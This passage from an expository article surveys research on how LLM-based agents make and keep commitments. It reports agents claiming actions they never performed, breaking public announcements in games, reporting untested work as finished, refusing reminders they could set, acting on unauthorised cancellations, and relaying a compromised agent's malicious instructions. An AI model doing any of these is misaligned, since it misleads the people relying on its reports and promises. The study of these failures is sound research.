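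Y could defend itself by committing never to pay. X would then have no reason to make the threat, since it would lose 1 by carrying it out and gain nothing. But Y has to commit first and X has to know about it, so the two are again racing to commit. If both commit without knowing what the other has done, X does the damage, Y loses 10 and X loses 1.

An outside enforcer can help by refusing to enforce threats, much as courts refuse to enforce contracts signed under duress. But agents that can bind themselves without an enforcer can still commit to carrying out threats.

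Another proposal is to give Y's agent a surrogate goal, which is an added goal that Y doesn't care about. For example, the agent might treat a worthless file as if losing it would cost 10, and pay to protect it just as it would for something valuable. If the file is slightly easier to threaten than what Y values, X will threaten the file instead. Y's agent may still pay 3, but if the two sides don't reach a deal and X carries out its threat, Y loses only the worthless file. The method works only if X believes the agent will pay to protect the file, and if the second target doesn't attract many more threats.

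## Commitments in agents built on language models

Unlike a rover's program, which stores its goal from one cycle to the next, a language model keeps nothing between calls. An earlier promise can affect its output only if the promise is in the text it receives. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore describe an agent built on a language model as a model plus a harness, the program that assembles each input text, runs the tools and keeps track of the agent's state.

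### Where a commitment can reside

A promise by such an agent can reside in five places:

| Place | What makes it persist | What erases it | How a partner can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained disposition | The model's weights | Further training or a new model | Only by testing the agent's behaviour |
| Instructions | The harness repeats them in every call | An edit by the operator | By reading them, if the operator publishes them |
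| Conversation history | The harness passes earlier messages back to the model | A new session, or a summary that leaves the promise out | By rereading the messages it can see itself |
| External memory | A file or database outside the model | Deletion or overwriting | By reading it, if the partner has access |
| The harness | Code that acts whatever the model writes | A change to the code or its stored data | By inspecting the code or its records, if the partner has access |

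Training can give a model a general inclination to keep promises, but the weights of a deployed model don't contain the promise it made this morning. The inclination may also disappear when the operator switches to a new version. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that an update can fundamentally change how a group of agents behaves, and calls for new tests of any updated agent. A partner that has counted an agent's kept promises, as Fiona counted Alan's, may have to restart the count after an update.

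Instructions and conversation history can hold a specific promise, but the model may not act on what they contain. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated company chat. Alice asks a shared assistant to book a room once an agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do so. Later, someone cancels the booking, and after some unrelated messages the agenda becomes final. In half the runs, the assistant's instructions include a rule that only the person who made a request, or someone that person names, may cancel it.

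Without the rule, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89 per cent of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83 per cent after a colleague of Alice's told them directly not to book the room. With the rule, both models usually asked Alice first. When Alice herself cancelled, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B still booked the room in 69 per cent of runs without the rule and 75 per cent with it, often only a few turns after acknowledging her message. Some models also dropped promises that nobody had cancelled, in 8 to 64 per cent of runs without the rule, partly because one type of request left out necessary details.

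In Levesque and colleagues' terms, Alice's wish for the room is the reason q for the commitment. A colleague's "don't bother" is at most evidence that q no longer holds, so the assistant should check with her. It should also check with her if she cancels and a colleague then tells it to go ahead. Without the rule, five of the six models acted on the colleague's word in at least 67 per cent of such runs.

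### Promises that nothing will carry out

The definition of a persistent goal assumes that the agent will keep running. A chat assistant with no scheduler may answer "I'll remind you tomorrow", but it won't run again until the user writes to it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or harness can carry out. A partner that knows the agent's set-up can recognise an empty commitment as soon as the agent makes it.

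Tang and colleagues gave 293 requests for later action, such as reminders and callbacks, to four openly available models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the models had no tools, 45.9 per cent of their replies failed. In most of these failures the model made an empty promise, and in the rest it claimed to have done something it had not done. The failure rate was 14.8 per cent with a scheduler and 28.8 per cent with a memory that lasted between sessions, partly because models with the memory often claimed to have saved a preference without calling the memory tool.

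Without tools, GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 per cent of its replies, mostly because it explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted. It also judged all the replies, including its own. Human annotators found its judgements somewhat too harsh on the smaller models. After allowing for this, Tang and colleagues still put the smaller models' failure rate without tools at 31.5 per cent or more.

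The researchers also tried three remedies. Telling the models plainly when they would run and what they would remember cut the failure rate to 25 per cent for models without tools, but made no difference for models with a scheduler. Stricter instructions to call the right tool or decline prevented more failures, but also led models with a scheduler to refuse more reminders they could have set. Checking every reply and having the model rewrite those that failed lowered the failure rate by 42.5 percentage points without tools and by 12.5 points with a scheduler. Rewriting makes the reply more honest but doesn't set the reminder.

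### Promises between agents

Those experiments concern promises to people. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested whether nine models would keep promises to other players in six games, each played once. The prompt contains an instruction to maximise the model's own payoff, along with the public announcements that it and the other players have made. The model then chooses its real action in private. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases, from 29 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

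This figure is a poor measure of how often agents break their word, because the researchers wrote the announcements and included every combination, even foolish ones. In one game, for example, a bar is pleasant only if fewer than half of the players go. If all of them have announced that they will go, a player who stays at home is better off and harms nobody. When the models could gain by breaking their word without harming the group, they did so 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 38.4 per cent when they could gain only at the group's expense.

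When they broke promises, most models showed little or no awareness of it in their written reasoning. The announcement was in the prompt, but it often had no visible effect on the choice.

In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let agents make their own promises. Five agents played each game for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, chose its action and then rated how much it trusted the others. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

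One of the games is a Prisoner's Dilemma for five diners who split the bill equally. An expensive meal is worth 10 to the diner and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. If everyone orders the cheap meal, each diner gets 3, and if everyone orders the expensive one, each gets 2. But whatever the others do, a diner who switches to the expensive meal gets 5 more in value and pays only 1.2 more.

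Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7 per cent of their announcements in this game. They promised to order the cheap meal but ordered the expensive one, and earned 2 each. Llama groups broke 98.4 per cent but earned 2.99 each, because they announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. A broken announcement is therefore not always a defection. Claude agents broke every promise in the first round, only 6 per cent in the second, and between 12 and 28 per cent in later rounds.

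No model was honest or dishonest in every game. Claude never broke a promise in a game where the reward depended on the least effort anyone made, but broke 61.9 per cent in one where somebody had to volunteer to give up some reward for the group. In the conditions with the most broken promises, the agent's private plan already included over 90 per cent of the breaks. These plans are text that a model produced, though, and may not reflect what determined its choice.

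Some agents did worse in mixed groups. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged a payoff of 0.02 per round at the restaurant, while each Claude agent averaged 2.62. The Llama agent tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would, but the others then ordered the expensive one. When GPT and Claude agents played together, they soon announced truthfully that they would order the expensive meal. They learned to predict one another, and their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but they did not learn to cooperate and their payoffs stayed at 2.

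The agents in both studies had instructions to do as well as possible for themselves, and nothing bound them to their announcements. Newer models have since replaced those tested in the second study. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how often agents in real use break promises than of differences in how models can treat the same announcement.

### Sharing a resource

A promise is harder to keep when there is a new temptation to break it every month. GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, puts five copies of a model in charge of a shared resource, such as the fish in a lake, for up to 12 months. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to take and then talk. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the lake holds at most 100 units of fish, whatever the agents leave doubles up to that limit, and the fish stock collapses if fewer than 5 units remain.

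If the lake starts with 100 units, the agents can take 50 a month indefinitely, or 10 each. If each takes 12 instead, they leave 40 units, which double to 80. The next month they leave 20, which double to 40. In the third month they empty the lake. Each has then caught at most 32 units, compared with 120 over a year at 10 a month.

One greedy agent can still come out ahead. If it takes 20 in the first month while the other four take 10 each, the stock falls to 80. The group can restore it by taking only 30 the next month, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy agent gets 6 more than if everyone had taken 10 each month, and each of the others gets 4 less.

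Only a small fraction of the models in the 2024 study sustained the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that most failures came from an inability to reason about the long-term consequences of taking too much. GovSim's designers therefore also tried a prompt, described in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), that included the most each agent could take without shrinking the stock if every agent took the same amount. This spares the agent part of the planning, but doesn't give it a reason to hold back if others won't.

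Poor planning can't fully explain why agents built on language models fail to cooperate. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews later work and reports that stronger reasoning does not reliably lead to cooperation, and that capable models can fail even when they would lose nothing by coordinating.

A successor to GovSim lets agents write their commitments into the simulation's code. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents decide how much fish to catch, discuss possible rules, write the rules as short programs and vote on them. A rule can fine an agent for taking too much, transfer fish between agents or remove an agent from the group. Because the simulation carries out the adopted rules, the agents don't have to trust one another to follow them.

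In the hardest version, the catch can't support all five agents. The agents readily wrote laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost never passed them. This may not have been a failure to value the group. If nobody would survive otherwise, the utilitarian welfare function favours such a law, but the egalitarian function is indifferent because the worst-off agent gets nothing either way.

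### Why teams fail at joint tasks

Teams of agents often fail even when their members share a goal. The usual starting point on these failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues. In an early version, described in *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), experts examined five systems on 150 tasks and identified 14 types of failure, which they grouped into poor design, misalignment between agents, and problems with checking the work and knowing when to stop. Clearer roles and better coordination weren't enough to solve these problems. The study later grew to more than 1,600 records from seven systems. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes its conclusion that better models alone won't remove all these failures, because capable individuals can still fail in a badly organised group.

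Such categories help describe a failure, but don't show what would have happened with a single agent. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *CooperBench*, using 652 programming tasks. Each task is to add two features to the same software. Two agents add one feature each, working in separate copies, and can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes and tests both features. The features are compatible, but the obvious ways of writing them often clash.

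Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, with each agent adding one feature, succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent adding both. Exchanging messages reduced clashes between their changes but did not raise the success rate. Agents left direct questions unanswered, sent information too late, broke explicit promises and overwrote work because they wrongly expected it to merge cleanly. The few pairs that divided up the work or negotiated well often succeeded.

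Many of the failures correspond to functions that the older theories of teamwork describe:

| What goes wrong | What the agent lacks |
|---|---|
| It has information its partner needs but doesn't send it, or sends it too late | A rule for when a message is worth sending |
| It doesn't notice that the joint task is over, or stops too soon | A shared record of whether the goal is achieved or impossible |
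| It reports work as finished without testing it | A check before the team treats the goal as achieved |
| It doesn't make a change it promised, while its partner relies on it | A lasting record of the promise, and a duty to announce withdrawal |
| It overwrites its partner's work | An up-to-date estimate of what the partner is doing |

The match doesn't prove that supplying the missing function would prevent the failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that one failure can have several interacting causes. The study also examined only unsuccessful discussions, so it can't show how often successful teams make the same mistakes.

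A single programmer agent avoids many of these problems because it makes the decisions about both features itself. It still has to test its work, but it doesn't need to communicate those decisions to a partner or rely on the partner to follow them.

### Whether explicit commitments help

Controlled comparisons of explicit commitment records are recent. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one, using teams of agents that build whole software projects. A leader divides the project among three workers. Each worker records a contract instead of sending free messages. The contract lists the functions others will use, with their inputs and outputs. The harness creates placeholders from the contract, so the other workers can start writing code that depends on these functions before they exist.

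When a worker submits its code, the harness compares it with the contract and rejects the code if it can prove a mismatch. If a worker changes a contract, the harness notifies every agent registered as depending on the changed part, and those agents can't finish until they have read the new version. Levesque and colleagues assign the duty to inform to the agents, but here the harness takes over part of it. In STEAM, each agent had to send such messages itself.

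Xue and colleagues compared this team with one that had the same plan, division of work and number of workers, but used free messages. Averaged over several models and three sets of tasks, the contracts team had a 28.2 per cent higher test pass rate and took 16.5 per cent less time. Its pass rate was 10.6 per cent higher than a single agent's. The larger gain over the other team suggests that three agents with free messages did worse than one agent, as in *CooperBench*, even though some of the models were much newer.

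The gain comes from shared discoveries as well as contracts. The harness stored what each worker had discovered and showed it to others when they opened the same code. In one set of tasks, the team with free messages had spent about 27 per cent of its text on repeated exploration, which shared discoveries address, and 22 per cent on redoing work because the parts didn't fit, which contracts address. The automatic check covers only the form of the code, so a function can have the promised name, inputs and outputs and still give wrong answers.

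An explicit commitment can save time without improving results. Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GenCoord*, paired agents in the video game Minecraft, where each knew something the other needed. One might see an order for a crafting table while the other knew which of them was supposed to make it. In *GenCoord*, an agent proposes the steps it will take together with the steps it wants from its partner. If the two fit together, they form a commitment with two parts:

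- The sender owes its partner the materials.
- Once the program has verified that the partner received them, the partner owes the finished work.

Small models trained for the task succeeded as often with this method as with free-form messages, but their median time to reach a commitment was 68.2 per cent shorter. Much of this reduction came from the compact notation, since agents that sent the same information in a longer structured format took almost as long as with free-form messages.

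Zhu and colleagues also check separately whether the agents fulfilled their commitment and whether they completed the original task. Two agents can do exactly what they agreed and still fail the task because they assigned it to the wrong agent.

Wei and colleagues tested a simpler record. Their assistant could keep a ledger of its promises, listing what it owed to whom and whether each promise was still open, and it saw this ledger after every message. In runs without the rule about who may cancel, the ledger reduced how often Qwen3.5-9B carried out a properly cancelled promise from 67 to 6 per cent. But all five models often recorded cancellations by people who had no right to make them, and then acted on those entries. Gemma's rate of wrongly dropping promises, after subtracting those it would have forgotten anyway, rose from 11 to 55 per cent.

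The ledger worked best together with the rule. gpt-6-luna handled 83 per cent of cases correctly with both, compared with 49 per cent with the rule alone. The other four models also improved, but by amounts that could be due to chance. A record makes an agent more consistent with whatever it has written down, so the agent also needs to know which events should change the record.

The central duty in a joint commitment is to tell partners when one privately discovers that the goal is finished or impossible. None of these experiments isolates that duty. In *AECP*, the harness announces changes to contracts, but a worker still has to recognise that a change is needed. Wei and colleagues' ledger covers one agent's promises to people. A closer test would give two teams a goal that one member of each team can discover is impossible. The teams would be identical except that only one would require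 that member to report the discovery.

Restricting how agents communicate can also stop them from spreading harm. In Xue and colleagues' tests, malicious instructions from a compromised agent reached other agents 95 per cent of the time through free-form messages, and never through the structured records.
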